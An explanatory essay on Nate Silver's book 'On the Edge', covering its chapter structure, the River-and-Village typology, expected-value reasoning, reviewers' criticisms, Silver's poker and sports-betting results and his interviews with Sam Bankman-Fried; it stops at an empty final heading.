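# Nate Silver's On the Edge: its argument, structure and research

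## The book, its author and the order of its chapters

*On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything* (2024) is a book about people who take calculated risks. Its author, Nate Silver, is an American statistician best known for forecasting elections. He argues that professional gamblers, venture capitalists, cryptocurrency traders, certain philosophers and the builders of artificial intelligence think in much the same way, and he calls their loose community the River. He says the River is gaining money and power over the Village, his name for the left-of-center establishment in government, much of the media and parts of academia. He thinks most people take too few risks with their money and careers, and that a few members of the River take far too many.

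Penguin Press published the hardcover on 13 August 2024. It has 559 pages, including about forty of source notes. The book followed *The Signal and the Noise*, Silver's 2012 bestseller about prediction. Silver reads the fifteen-hour audiobook himself, and Hanania (2024), in *The Village and the River*, found his impressions of the interviewees very funny. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Silver for the paperback's release in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies* (2025). The paperback has a new foreword, according to ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*.

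### From poker to election forecasts

In the introduction, Silver describes how he became a professional poker player, which he was from 2004 to 2007. In 2003 Chris Moneymaker, an accountant from Nashville, qualified online for the main event of the World Series of Poker and won $2.5 million. The event had 839 entrants that year and 8,773 three years later. Silver was then a consultant in his twenties who played online through the night and struggled through the day at the office. He soon made more from poker than from consulting, and within about six months he quit to play and to work for Baseball Prospectus, a baseball statistics startup.

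Silver's income from poker did not last. Losing players went broke, gave up or got better, and in late 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which its backers had attached to an unrelated security bill. The act put rules on payment processors that made it hard to get money in and out of poker sites, though it did not ban online poker itself. Inexperienced players, whose losses paid the professionals, therefore stayed away. Silver had more or less lost his job and wanted the people responsible to lose theirs. He started following politics and saw the Republicans lose both chambers that November. About six months later he gave up professional poker, and in 2008 he founded FiveThirtyEight, a website for statistical election forecasts. Its readership grew from a few hundred a day to hundreds of thousands by that year's Election Day. He left the site in 2023 and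 now writes a newsletter, *Silver Bulletin*.

Silver writes about the River as a member of it, and he calls the 2016 presidential election a "litmus test" for who else in his life belonged to the tribe, a test that makes sense only to someone who knows what expected value is. On the eve of the election, his model gave Donald Trump about a 29 percent chance of winning, while betting markets gave him about 17 percent and many pundits gave him less. When Trump won, some readers were furious with Silver for getting it wrong. Others thanked him because they had used his forecast to place a winning bet.

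### Expected value and the 2016 bet

The expected value (EV) of a choice is its average result, found by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The Daily Economy's *Village and River at the Poker Table* gives the example of a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and costs $20 on tails. Its EV is half of $100 minus half of $20, or $40, so a gambler should want to take the bet repeatedly. Poker players call a bet with a positive EV "+EV".

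For 2016, take a contract that pays one dollar if Trump wins and nothing if he loses. A market that puts his chances at 17 percent will sell it for about 17 cents. A bettor who trusts the 29 percent forecast reckons as follows:

- Expected payout: 0.29 × $1 + 0.71 × $0 = $0.29
- Expected profit: $0.29 − $0.17 = $0.12, or about 71 percent of the stake

By this bettor's own numbers, the most likely result was losing all 17 cents. Each contract ended up paying a dollar, a profit of 83 cents, or nearly five times the stake. In the Washington Examiner's *Nate Silver's risky business*, Michael Rosen mistakenly writes that people who bet on Trump earned 74 percent. That is roughly the return they could expect beforehand, averaged over winning and losing.

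The $74 figure works out exactly at odds of five to one, which The Point's *The Bookmaker* (2024) uses for the same bet. Someone who stakes $100 at those odds and believes Trump has a 29 percent chance of winning has an expected profit of $74. Someone who believes his chance is 2 percent, about what the Huffington Post gave him, has an expected loss of $88. Both would have called Clinton the favorite, but only the first should have bet against her, which is why Silver cares so much about a difference that most of his readers ignored.

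A single election cannot show that 29 percent was a better estimate than 17 percent, since events with a 17 percent chance also happen. A forecaster earns trust over many forecasts, if events given a 29 percent chance happen about 29 percent of the time. A positive expected value also does not determine how much to bet. In *Uncertainty is unpleasant and we work hard to talk it away* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses the Kelly criterion, a gambling rule that ties the size of a bet to the bettor's total resources. For the 17-cent contract, the rule gives (0.29 − 0.17) ÷ (1 − 0.17), or about 14 percent of the bettor's money. Gelman thinks the book's title is misleading because good gamblers know where the edge is and do not risk everything.

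### Why casinos lead to AI

According to Max Chafkin in Bloomberg Businessweek, quoted on Penguin Random House's page for *On the Edge*, Silver first meant to write mostly about gambling but widened the book as he became convinced that gambling could serve as a framework for understanding risk-takers in other fields. Greg Fournier, in National Review's *Nate Silver's Latest Doesn't Glitter*, found a slightly different history in the acknowledgments, where Silver recalls bringing his editor three ideas for a book (gambling, game theory and AI) and ending up with all three. In this version, AI was a rival proposal from the start rather than an outgrowth of the gambling material, which may be why some reviewers notice a break between the two subjects.

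Silver chose this order because, as he says early in the book, poker and sports betting are not fundamentally different from trading stock options or investing in startups. Each involves the same calculation, but the inputs become less certain as the book goes on. A poker player knows what is in the deck and can calculate many of the odds. A sports bettor has to estimate them, against a bookmaker who is estimating too. A venture capitalist, who buys shares in very young companies, is guessing about businesses that barely exist. Bayesian Investor's *On the Edge* (2024), a review by a stock-market investor who counts himself in the River, gives the book's figures for the best venture capital firms. They at least break even on about half their investments, but depend mostly on the tenth or so that return ten times the money or more. (One tenfold winner among ten equal stakes already repays the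 whole outlay.) Advanced AI has no past cases to count, and everyone stands to lose, including people who never placed a bet.

On the Edge introduces two more groups before it turns to AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, for instance by working out which charity saves the most lives per dollar. The rationalists are a community, centered on blogs and forums, that tries to reason better and has long worried about the dangers of AI. The two groups overlap, and Silver puts both in the River.

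### The contents, chapter by chapter

Silver divides the book into two parts, "Gambling" and "Risk", with a halftime between them, and numbers the chapters as a sort of running joke. In *Book Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses his own four-part division, which keeps the gambling chapters together and splits the second half into business, cryptocurrency and AI.

In the prologue, "Motivation", Silver introduces the River and says it is winning. Chapter 0, the introduction, opens in April 2021 at a poker tournament in Hollywood, Florida, the first really big one in the United States since the pandemic began. It drew 2,482 players, up from 1,360 two years earlier. Silver finished 161st and collected $7,465, but still lost money on the trip. By the time he flew home, he had noticed that COVID had let people see how much their appetites for risk differed, and that he belonged in the poker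 world. The rest of the chapter sets out the traits of the River and the Village. In WBUR's *Nate Silver talks risk in his new book 'On the Edge'* (2024), he reduced the River's traits to an analytical approach and a fierce will to win.

Part 1 takes up roughly the first two hundred pages. Chapter 1, "Optimization", is about poker as mathematics, including game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose) and the computer programs that players now use to work out near-unbeatable strategies. Chapter 2, "Perception", is about the human side of poker, with sections on reading opponents and hiding one's own nerves, and a long inquiry into alleged cheating in a livestreamed game in 2022. Chapter 3, "Consumption", covers the casino business, including the history of Las Vegas and the slot machines on which customers are certain to lose in the long run. Chapter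 4, "Competition", is about sports betting. It covers both finding good bets and the surprising difficulty of getting large ones accepted.

Halftime has one chapter, "Inspiration". It comes fifth but is numbered 13 because it lists thirteen habits of successful risk-takers. Silver draws them partly from five people whose risks are mostly physical: an astronaut, an athlete, an explorer, a lieutenant general and an inventor. The habits include preparing thoroughly, judging decisions by how they were made rather than how they turned out, and having a "raise-or-fold" attitude, a term from poker that means either committing properly or getting out.

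Part 2 begins with Chapter 5, "Acceleration", on Silicon Valley: the investors, the founders they back and their quarrel with Washington. Silver describes the next three chapters as a book within a book, structured like a play in five acts. Its central figure is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. Chapter 6, "Illusion", covers the cryptocurrency boom and his rise and fall in it. Chapter 7, "Quantification", is about effective altruists, rationalists and the attempt to put numbers on moral questions. In Chapter 8, "Miscalculation", Silver returns to Bankman-Fried and asks how he misjudged risk. Chapter ∞, "Termination", is about AI and the possibility that it ends human civilization. Chapter 1776, "Foundation", follows. The back matter includes a note on methods and sources and a glossary, "How to Speak Riverian", which a newcomer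 might want to read first.

### Chapter 1776

The chapter's number, 1776, stands for the founding of the United States, and Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in the same year. Silver opens the chapter by saying that risk-takers have been winning ever since. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the chapter a somewhat surprising ode to classical liberalism, the tradition of individual liberty, open markets and limited government. Silver draws on Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian who credits modern prosperity to the freedom and respect that some societies began to give ordinary people who tried new things. According to Gelman, Silver believes that successful government policies have encouraged calculated risk-taking.

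Silver proposes agency, plurality and reciprocity as a new motto for an age of AI, in place of the French liberty, equality and fraternity. Agency, as he uses the word, means having good options, with costs a person can see and no addictive trap. The slot machines of Chapter 3 plainly fail this standard. Plurality means that no single group or ideology dominates, and this applies to the River as much as to the Village. Reciprocity, which comes from game theory, means treating other people as intelligent players who will respond to one's actions.

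These are values rather than policies, and they do little to settle the preceding chapter's hard question of how fast anyone should build powerful AI. Bayesian Investor thought the motto felt "kind of good" but did not want to adopt it because it did not express his goals clearly enough. Still, plurality has some significance at the end of a book about a small community that is winning, because if Silver means it, he cannot want the River to win outright.

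### Whether it holds together

Reviewers disagreed about the book's structure more than about almost anything else in it. Fournier thought Silver had put together two or three half-baked ideas under deadline pressure. He liked the introduction best, found the book's purpose less clear after it, and would have cut the thirteen habits. He also doubted that the book could be unified by the fact that everyone in it takes some kind of risk.

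The Daily Economy's *Poker is Fun, AI is Intimidating* presents a sharper version of the complaint. A poker professional makes money through small, constrained moves that let him keep playing, while AI companies, if their critics are right, may be risking everything at once. The review therefore questions why readers need half a book about casinos to understand AI companies. Silver warns readers against skipping ahead, but the reviewer suspects that a firmer editor would have split the book in two.

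Rosen, by contrast, thinks the theme of risk is enough to connect the chapters, and that the poker chapters supply the vocabulary for the second half, which he considers more interesting. *Village and River at the Poker Table*, a more sympathetic piece also in the Daily Economy, treats expected value as the guiding idea throughout, but admits that the link from poker to philosophy feels strange. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Taking a Risk With Nate Silver* (2024), Charles Fain Lehman found the stories disjointed, the book too long and the chapter numbers too cute, but thought the basic concept made sense.

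The objection about poker and AI is a good one, but it overlooks the Bankman-Fried chapters that come between them. Bankman-Fried defended bets that could end in total ruin as long as the average outcome was positive. The order of the chapters helps here. After two hundred pages about people who protect their chips so they can keep playing, a reader can readily see what is wrong with such bets and apply the same worry to AI. Fournier's complaint about the book's length is stronger. The slot machines come back in the idea of agency, but it is hard to say what the 2022 cheating inquiry or most of the thirteen habits contribute to the last two chapters.

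## The claim that these risk-takers share one way of thinking

Silver sorts the River's traits into two groups. What he calls the cognitive cluster includes analytical and abstract reasoning, as well as model building, by which he means deriving general rules from particular observations. A poker player might notice that one opponent folds to big bets. If she also works out that a $100 bluff into a $100 pot breaks even when opponents fold half the time, she has a model that she can use against people she has never met. The personality cluster contains competitiveness, independence from consensus and risk tolerance. Silver writes that Riverians are trying to beat the market, which nobody can do by always agreeing with it.

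One cognitive trait these risk-takers share, in Silver's account, is decoupling, which means judging a question apart from its social or political context. Silver told Walt Hickey, in *Nate Silver, On The Edge*, that it is like separating the art from the artist. If a director with a criminal record makes a film, someone who decouples asks whether the film is good and treats whether to buy a ticket, which pays the director, as a separate question that may have a different answer. Someone who doesn't decouple may find the first question a bit suspect, because praising the film also helps the director. Readers of Silver's election forecasts need to make the same separation. Whether Trump will win is a different question from whether he should, and a reader who confuses the two will probably resent the forecast.

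The idea is older than the book. Drossbucket's *The cognitive decoupling elite* (2018) traces it to the psychologist Keith Stanovich, through a summary by the blogger Sarah Constantin. In her account, Stanovich treats the ability to block out context and follow formal rules as a main component of performance on intelligence tests. Constantin speculated that there might be an elite who are unusually good at this, a group similar to what Silver later called the River.

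Brad DeLong, a Berkeley economist who calls himself a "subchief" of the Village, objects that a lot of decoupling is stupid because the issues are connected. He is right about some cases. A director's record doesn't affect whether his last film was good, but it may well matter to whether a studio should hire him again. Decoupling works when the context left out doesn't affect the answer, and there is no formula for determining when that is true.

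### The Village and the quarrel

Silver described the River and the Village to Hickey as two rival elites, each perhaps half a percent of the population. In what he called the nice version, the Village is a community that decides by consensus and looks after the group. He also described it as averse to risk and said it throws out people who say the wrong things. He leaves out some of the more quantitative academic fields, such as economics.

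DeLong quotes much of Silver's list of the River's complaints about the Village. Riverians think that Villagers' claims to expertise have become hard to tell apart from Democratic partisanship, and that Villagers don't notice how much fashion and confirmation bias shape their views. They accuse the Village of stifling competition by caring more about equal outcomes than equal opportunity. They also find it paternalistic and neurotic, and think its attempts to regulate speech are hypocritical. They distrust political parties in general because each party bundles dozens of largely unrelated positions.

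Villagers think the River is naive about politics. They think Trump and the Republican Party have features of a fascist movement, and that people who respond with probabilities and free-speech principles are missing the obvious. Silver told Hickey that each side's criticisms of the other are mostly true. He added that technology investors go "way out of their lanes", especially on politics, and that too little of their money reaches women and minority founders.

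Silver dates much of the bad feeling in Silicon Valley to the 2016 election, after which, he writes, everyone got mad at each other. Mowshowitz, who sides with the River on this, says many people blamed Trump's victory on a few Facebook advertisements, and that technology companies learned to expect blame for anything they were involved in. Silver also points to Google's firing of James Damore, an engineer who had criticized the company's diversity policies. Silver saw the firing as a shift because people in Silicon Valley had been supposed to feel free to voice unpopular and possibly wrong ideas.

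UnHerd's *the men who risk everything* (2024) describes two episodes that Silver treats as signs of open conflict between the River and the Village. In the first, the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman led a successful campaign to remove Claudine Gay as president of Harvard, which Silver calls the most quintessential Village institution. Silver considers her removal "a symbolic coup" for the River. In the second, The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement.

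Silver bases his claim that the River is winning mainly on money. In an excerpt published by Vanity Fair as *Poker Pros, Crypto Kings, and Tech Titans*, he says that Silicon Valley and Wall Street keep accumulating wealth, that Las Vegas keeps taking in more, and that people who understand algorithms have the greatest advantage in a world that runs on computation. Americans lost about $60 billion at licensed casinos and online gambling operations in 2022, a record even after adjusting for inflation. He concedes that the public trusts the big technology companies less than it did, but he thinks they can do without that trust as long as they attract talent and customers.

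These facts show that certain industries are growing, but not that a way of thinking made them grow. The $60 billion casino figure is awkward evidence for that claim, since most of the money came from people making bad bets.

### A classification without a sample

Silver says in Audible's *Nate Silver's “On the Edge” shows what we can learn* (2024) that the idea of two camps emerged as he talked to some 200 people over three years and noticed that poker players, financiers and people working on crypto or AI reasoned alike. That is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but to test it, a researcher would give the same measures of decoupling, competitiveness and risk tolerance to poker players, founders, journalists, civil servants and a sample of everyone else, and check whether the traits occur together. Silver reports no such study. He was also guessing when he told Hickey that a survey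 of the River would probably find more Harris voters than Trump voters, since he had not run one.

Some readers do recognize themselves in Silver's description. Mowshowitz calls the scheme a "fake framework" of the kind every such book needs, but is convinced that the River exists and that he lives there. Bayesian Investor, another self-declared member, finds it somewhat arbitrary how unrelated beliefs came to go together and advises against looking for a more rigorous definition. Gelman is pretty sure he lives on the River too. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, since all three know some of these worlds from the inside. But people readily recognize themselves in a description that makes them analytical, brave and independent. DeLong, who accepts most of the Village label, objects to "not quantitative" and says that whether he is too risk-averse depends on the actual calculations.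 That is a very Riverian answer, although Silver could reply that he had already made an exception for economists.

Silver also defines the River by traits but the Village largely by employers and politics, so one person can belong to both. Gelman's example is Barack Obama, a liberal law professor and Democratic politician who has the manner of a technocrat and probably has friends who talk about expected value. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *a high decoupling failure* asserts that decoupling is unrelated to the left-right divide. If so, many left-of-center professionals should be decouplers.

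### Is risk tolerance one trait?

Silver himself raises a difficulty with this claim in the introduction, which WBUR excerpted. He calls risk-taking understudied and says researchers are divided over whether some people take more risks in general or only in particular areas of life. His favorite example is Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor who served on President Biden's COVID-19 advisory board. In May 2022 Emanuel wrote that he was avoiding indoor restaurants because he worried about long COVID, and also boasted of riding a motorcycle. Motorcycles are about thirty times as deadly as cars per mile traveled. Silver thinks this pair of preferences is insane, but admits that some of his own are hard to defend.

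Psychologists have measured this, with mixed results. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A domain-specific risk-attitude scale*, asked American undergraduates how likely they were to do various risky things in five areas: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The students were not consistently bold or cautious across the five. Much of the difference between areas came from how risky and how rewarding they thought each activity was, rather than from their attitude to risk itself. So Emanuel may have thought long COVID more likely, or motorcycling more fun, than Silver did.

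In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni, Mata and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults and retested 109 of them six months later. Some measures asked people to describe their own attitudes, some asked them to choose between gambles for real money, and some counted risky things they actually did, such as smoking. The self-descriptions shared a general factor that extended to real activities and stayed stable over the six months, but they correlated only weakly with the choices between gambles. This matters for Silver's book, which starts with poker, because how someone bets in a game may be a poor guide to how they run the rest of their life.

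Gelman's account of himself fits the domain-specific view. He fears risk in his personal life and does not borrow money, weighs uncertainty carefully in his statistical work, and threw himself into his career when people told him his big book was not a savvy move. He thinks most people are a similar mixture. He also doubts that one set of skills covers the River. A statistician and a poker player both need some mathematics and a willingness to learn from data, but the poker player must also deceive people and detect deception, which Gelman says he is bad at.

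Silver's best defense is that he claims less than the word "risk-taker" suggests. He puts risk tolerance in the personality cluster because breaking with the herd is not the safest professional path, and he says this holds whether a Riverian is reckless or timid elsewhere. On that reading, Emanuel's motorcycle is irrelevant. But the shared trait is then only a willingness to take unusual chances with one's money and career, and Silver looks for it in people who risked something quite different.

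### The thirteen habits

The five physical risk-takers of the halftime chapter are Kathryn Sullivan (the astronaut), Dave Anderson (a former professional football player), Victor Vescovo (the explorer), H. R. McMaster (the lieutenant general) and Katalin Karikó (the inventor, whose research led to the mRNA vaccines). The label is odd in Karikó's case, since what she mainly risked was her career. Silver uses them, along with his gamblers and investors, to illustrate the thirteen habits:

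1. They stay cool under pressure.
2. They have courage and relish competition.
3. They have strategic empathy, meaning they can see a contest from an opponent's side.
4. They care about the process behind a decision more than its result.
5. They take shots, knowing the risks and accepting failure.
6. They commit fully or quit ("raise or fold").
7. They prepare, so that their intuitions are good ones.
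8. They choose which details deserve attention.
9. They adapt to new threats and opportunities.
10. They estimate well and will put numbers on a hunch.
11. They try to stand out rather than fit in.
12. They are contrarian for a reason, with a theory of why the conventional wisdom is wrong.
13. Money is not what drives them.

The best evidence for a common way of thinking is in the seventh habit on Silver's list. Vescovo, who also served as a commander in the Navy Reserve, disliked the film *Top Gun: Maverick* because its hero tells other pilots to trust their gut. He told Silver that the best military operations are boring ones in which everything goes to plan, and that training takes over when something goes wrong. Silver compares this to poker players who study computer solutions until the right play becomes automatic, which frees them to think about unusual hands. The parallel is real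 and not obvious, but it is not unique to the River. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review points out that emergency doctors, whom he considers about as Village as anyone can be, make good decisions under pressure without thinking in expected values.

Leif Weatherby and Ben Recht, in The Point, call the habits incredibly banal and say Silver could have taken them from a few business books. That criticism fits "courage" better than it fits some of the others. Bayesian Investor can rarely tell whom he is trading against, but his rule for strategic empathy is to always ask why a competent person would take the other side. He says focusing on the wrong evidence caused perhaps a third of his stock market errors. He thinks some of the habits are good forecasting advice, while others serve more as tests of who belongs.

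A bigger weakness is that Silver derived the list mostly from people who succeeded. If failed founders and broke gamblers were just as brave and contrarian, those habits don't explain success, and some of them might make ruin more likely. When Hickey pointed out that such books tend to follow only winners, Silver called it a fair criticism but noted that he had included gambling addiction, a day trader who lost a million dollars and Bankman-Fried.

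The five also fit the typology badly. Silver told Audible that they are outside the quantitative category, and in the book he says only that they are rigorous thinkers and definitely not part of the Village. They have many of the personality traits in the cluster but rely less on mathematics. Mowshowitz notes that an astronaut can do well without being contrarian, and that some founders do well without knowing the odds, contrary to the fifth habit. Silver largely agrees about founders. He says Silicon Valley depends on a partnership between risk-tolerant investors and "risk-ignorant" founders, which is hard to reconcile with a single way of thinking about risk.

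### Who carries the risk

The investors in that partnership may not be taking much risk either. Silver told Hickey that a founder bets ten years on an idea that probably won't work, while a venture capital firm puts 15 or 20 such bets into a fund every year. At the best firms, one company in ten becomes a big winner. At that rate, a founder has a 10 percent chance of a big win, while a fund with 20 companies has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of holding at least one big winner, if the companies' fortunes are independent. They aren't quite, since startups boom and slump together. After seeing private data from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the most prominent firms, Silver concluded that such a business has good years and great years but never a bad one. His conclusion applies to the top firms; the average firm does much worse. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Silver for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice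 organization that grew out of effective altruism, suggested that venture capitalists may boast about risk while pushing all of it onto entrepreneurs.

Weatherby and Recht make this the center of their critique. They argue that the real winners in a world of constant betting are casino owners and bookmakers, who use data as skillfully as anyone and take no risks at all, because their customers' losses guarantee the profit. They say Silver mistakes these owners for gamblers. But casinos do take some risk, since they can fail, and Silver cites Trump's failures in that business. Silver can also answer that the River is about finding bets with a positive expected value, and that owning a slot machine is an excellent one. That would mean skill at calculating unites the River and a taste for danger has little to do with it, which would make his typology more accurate but the book's title less so.

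Inherited or accumulated advantages may also explain some of what looks like superior judgment. Silver told Hickey that success at the top venture firms may be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the best founders come to them first. Bayesian Investor reports that founders tend to come from moderately comfortable homes but seldom from very rich ones, whose children have less reason to gamble years of work. He wonders why a rival firm doesn't back the good founders whom others overlook. Silver's answer is that startups prefer money from prestigious firms, so newcomers seldom displace the old ones.

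### Effective altruists

Silver told 80,000 Hours that effective altruists share the River's habits of quantifying and decoupling, and that he thinks they are unselfish, intelligent and doing a huge amount of good, partly by getting billionaires to give money away carefully. But they lack the discipline that feedback imposes on gamblers and investors. A poker player with a bad model loses money until she fixes it or quits. Effective altruists have less of their own at stake, so in his view they sometimes learn less about the limits of models, and they can be too trusting, as they were with Bankman-Fried. Silver's book quotes a remark that in 2022 the movement felt like the world's biggest "trust bubble". The lack of feedback must be worst for causes such as preventing a catastrophe decades away, where a donor may never find out whether the estimate was any good.

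Silver also objects to the movement's moral theory. Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce, and the strict version associated with the philosopher Peter Singer counts everyone's well-being equally, strangers and family alike. Silver asks readers to imagine letting the ten people who matter most to them die painlessly so that eleven random strangers live. Strict impartiality favors the trade, and he expects most people to refuse it. He has more sympathy for rule utilitarianism, which asks what general rules would work out best. Impartiality is decoupling applied to ethics, because it ignores context such as the fact that one of the ten is the reader's mother. Although Silver likes decoupling, he thinks this context should count.

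Bayesian Investor, who usually calls himself an effective altruist, also rejects the trade, but thinks Silver makes the movement sound more utilitarian than it is. He says that Singer and a few other strict utilitarians helped start it, but that the people who decide where donations go have mostly rejected the pure theory. That answers the philosophical complaint fairly well but does not address the one about feedback, since a donor with moderate views can go uncorrected as easily as a strict utilitarian.

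### The people outside both camps

Weatherby and Recht point out that Silver's map of the River and the Village leaves out autoworkers, librarians, schoolteachers and farmers. Gelman makes the point more gently, describing the two groups as small tribes in a large society, one of which wants to make money from the masses and the other to boss them around. Silver can adequately reply that he presents the two camps as competing elites and never claims that they cover everybody.

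The reply doesn't work for the political right, which has elites of its own. Fournier asks in National Review where to place J. D. Vance, Mitch McConnell, Ron DeSantis and the Republicans who passed the online gambling law. Silver does discuss Trump, but considers him neither a Villager nor a Riverian. Gelman proposes a third camp, the Fort, for cautious establishment conservatives such as Senator Ted Cruz and Justice Samuel Alito, who resemble Villagers in everything but their politics. Mowshowitz proposes another, the Wilderness, for the Village's natural enemies. Trump's supporters hate the Village, he says, but most of them find the River alien too and don't think in probabilities any more than Villagers do. He also thinks some Riverians, such as Elon Musk, end up in the Wilderness after the Village casts them out.

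The omission damages the claim about power more than the claim about thinking, since poker players and venture capitalists could reason alike however many other camps there are. Trump won the presidency again in November 2024, three months after the book appeared, with Musk among his most prominent backers. This was a heavy defeat for the Village, so in a two-camp scheme it would have to count as a win for the River. But Silver says Trump doesn't belong to the River, and thinks most Riverians would have voted for his opponent.

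## What Silver learned from gambling and from two hundred interviews

Silver learned much of what he knows about the River by gambling, and most of the rest by interviewing its members. His gambling is easier to judge because he publishes his results, including the unimpressive ones.

### Poker and sports betting

Silver finished 161st in the Florida poker tournament that opens the book, which put him in the top 7 percent and won him about twice the $3,500 entry fee. He admits in the introduction that he did not play well. Masks and plexiglass dividers made his opponents hard to read, and his hands sometimes trembled when he bet. He later went over a few hands with his poker coach, and he had overplayed and overthought nearly all of them.

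Tournaments pay most of the prize money to a few players, so even very good ones can go a long time without a profit. To work out how long, Silver invented Pretty Good Penelope, a professional ranked somewhere between 100th and 200th on the live tournament circuit, and simulated her year ten thousand times using payout tables from real tournaments. According to the results Mowshowitz quotes, Penelope makes about $240,000 in an average year, before taxes and travel, but has to put up more than $1 million in entry fees. She loses money almost half the time, and fifty years of play would not be enough to even out her luck.

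Silver also spent a year betting seriously on professional basketball. He staked $1,809,006 on individual games and finished $5,242 ahead, a return of 0.3 percent. Bettors usually have to risk $110 to win $100, so someone picking teams at random would lose about 4.5 percent, or $82,000 on the same stakes. Silver did well compared with that, but one year is too short to show that he had an edge. If his bets averaged $2,000, he made about 900, and luck alone would typically move his total by about $57,000 in either direction.

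Silver learned more from how the bookmakers treated him. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024), he said that six or seven of New York's nine retail betting sites had limited his bets. He had made little effort to hide his strategy. He bet as soon as a site posted its odds, before other people's bets had corrected them, and looked for odds out of line with those on other sites. He said a site may accept a million dollars from one customer and refuse $50 from him on the same game. In *The NBA gambling scandal, explained by an actual gambler*, he adds that betting provides only a small fraction of his income, partly because of these limits.

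Ed Miller, who wrote a book on the logic of sports betting, told Silver that finding good bets is easier than finding someone who will keep taking them. Mowshowitz, a former professional sports bettor, thinks both are hard. The bookmakers who accept large bets also tend to have the most accurate odds, so a method that works for $100 bets may fail for $10,000 bets.

Silver also visited the back room of the Westgate's sportsbook in Las Vegas, where perhaps ten people made some three thousand changes to the odds by hand in a shift. An outsider would probably assume that a computer did this. Mowshowitz had bet against sportsbooks for years and still assumed so until he saw the inside of one.

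Silver's experience helps less with the games he avoids, such as slot machines, which most casino customers play and almost nobody can beat. Perhaps the most shocking thing he learned about them came from the research of Natasha Schüll, an anthropologist, who told him that many of the problem gamblers she met did not want to win. A jackpot interrupts their playing with lights, alarms and an attendant bringing a tax form. Problem gamblers are a small share of slot players but may provide 30 to 60 percent of the revenue.

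Silver told Tyler Cowen that he would probably ban slot machines and allow nearly everything else. He said that poker and sports betting, which he does himself, attract mostly people with fairly high incomes who can afford to lose. Mowshowitz also likes sports betting but now opposes allowing it on phones, because studies found sharp falls in savings and creditworthiness in states that permitted it. Silver may be too easy on the games he enjoys. Publishers Weekly found him blithe about a society built on gambling, which is unfair to his pages on slot machines but fits his view of sports betting better.

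### What Americans lose

Silver estimates that Americans lost about $130 billion gambling in 2022: $60 billion at licensed casinos and online operations, about $40 billion in unlicensed and illegal gambling, and about $30 billion in state lotteries. The $40 billion figure is presumably the least certain, since illegal bookmakers don't publish accounts. Mowshowitz calculates that the total was around $500 per adult, though most people lost little or nothing and a few lost a great deal.

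These are losses, and Silver says the amount wagered was roughly ten times as large, or more than $1 trillion. Mowshowitz accepts that multiple for casinos but not for lotteries, where the state keeps about 35 cents of each dollar. At that rate, $30 billion in lottery losses means about $86 billion in tickets, rather than $300 billion. Silver's total still holds, because ten times the other $100 billion in losses is already $1 trillion.

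### Who the two hundred were

Silver gives a round figure of 200 interviews for the book. Fournier, in National Review, puts the number at nearly 200 and says the interviews supplied most of the book's material. Silver spoke to poker players, casino developers, crypto investors, psychologists, pseudonymous bloggers and a sex therapist. Among the best known were Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal; Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; and the philosopher Peter Singer. Silver also interviewed the physical risk-takers in the halftime chapter, such as Karikó and Vescovo. He talked to Mowshowitz but did not quote him.

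Silver chose his interviewees informally. He started with an outline of subjects that interested him, flew to Florida for the poker tournament and, as he put it to Cowen, branched out from there. A day trader who had lost a million dollars became an interviewee by emailing him. Willingness to talk mattered too. Silver told Hickey that hedge fund managers have smaller egos than venture capitalists and so talk less, which is one reason Wall Street gets only about half a chapter's worth of material, scattered through the book.

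Silver uses real names for most of the people in the book, but he couldn't include everything he heard. Two-thirds of the way through an interview, a professional slots player asked Silver not to use his real name. Silver saw no value in exposing him, though he thought the man was probably identifiable anyway. When Silver asked why so few women play poker, he often heard the worst stories about men's behavior only after he turned off the recorder.

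Silver's interviews work best when he can compare them with other sources. For the sports betting chapter, he talked to professional bettors and to executives at DraftKings and FanDuel, which try to limit such bettors, so he could check each side's account against the other's. In the 2022 cheating case, he interviewed Robbi Lew, who had called an enormous bet with a very weak hand and won. Her explanation did not fully make sense, but thousands of poker players had searched nineteen hours of recordings of her play and found no other hand that looked like cheating. Silver put the chance that she cheated at 35 or 40 percent. Mowshowitz finds that estimate reasonable, though he would bet on her innocence at those odds.

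Silver sometimes got direct answers to direct questions. Thiel preaches against obsessing over rivals, so Silver asked whether he had been a hypocrite to devote himself to destroying Nick Denton, whose publication had outed Thiel as gay. Thiel quickly conceded the point.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

Silver questioned Sam Bankman-Fried more persistently than almost anyone. A reviewer for the Cato Institute calls these conversations the backbone of the second half of the book and thinks many of the other interviews slow it down. Silver told 80,000 Hours that he and Bankman-Fried spoke five or six times before, during and after FTX's bankruptcy. Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, says they talked over Zoom, in the Bahamas, at an expensive Manhattan restaurant and at the home of Bankman-Fried's parents in California.

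FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, held its customers' money while they traded. Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, and when its bets went wrong he used FTX customers' deposits to cover the losses. The exchange collapsed in November 2022. When Silver saw him in the Bahamas the next month, Bankman-Fried had already resigned, but he could still see FTX's live trading records and asked Silver to keep this quiet. Silver realized that Bankman-Fried was imagining FTX restarting with himself in a central role.

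Bankman-Fried told Silver that FTX collapsed because a few manageable mistakes had added up, and that he had lost track of the amounts. Silver compares this to a pilot who blames a crash on having drunk three bottles of whiskey and punched out his copilot. Silver concluded that the story was almost entirely false. At the trial, he noticed that Bankman-Fried contradicted things he had said in their interviews. A reporter who had met Bankman-Fried only once would have been less likely to catch this. A judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

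### The coin toss

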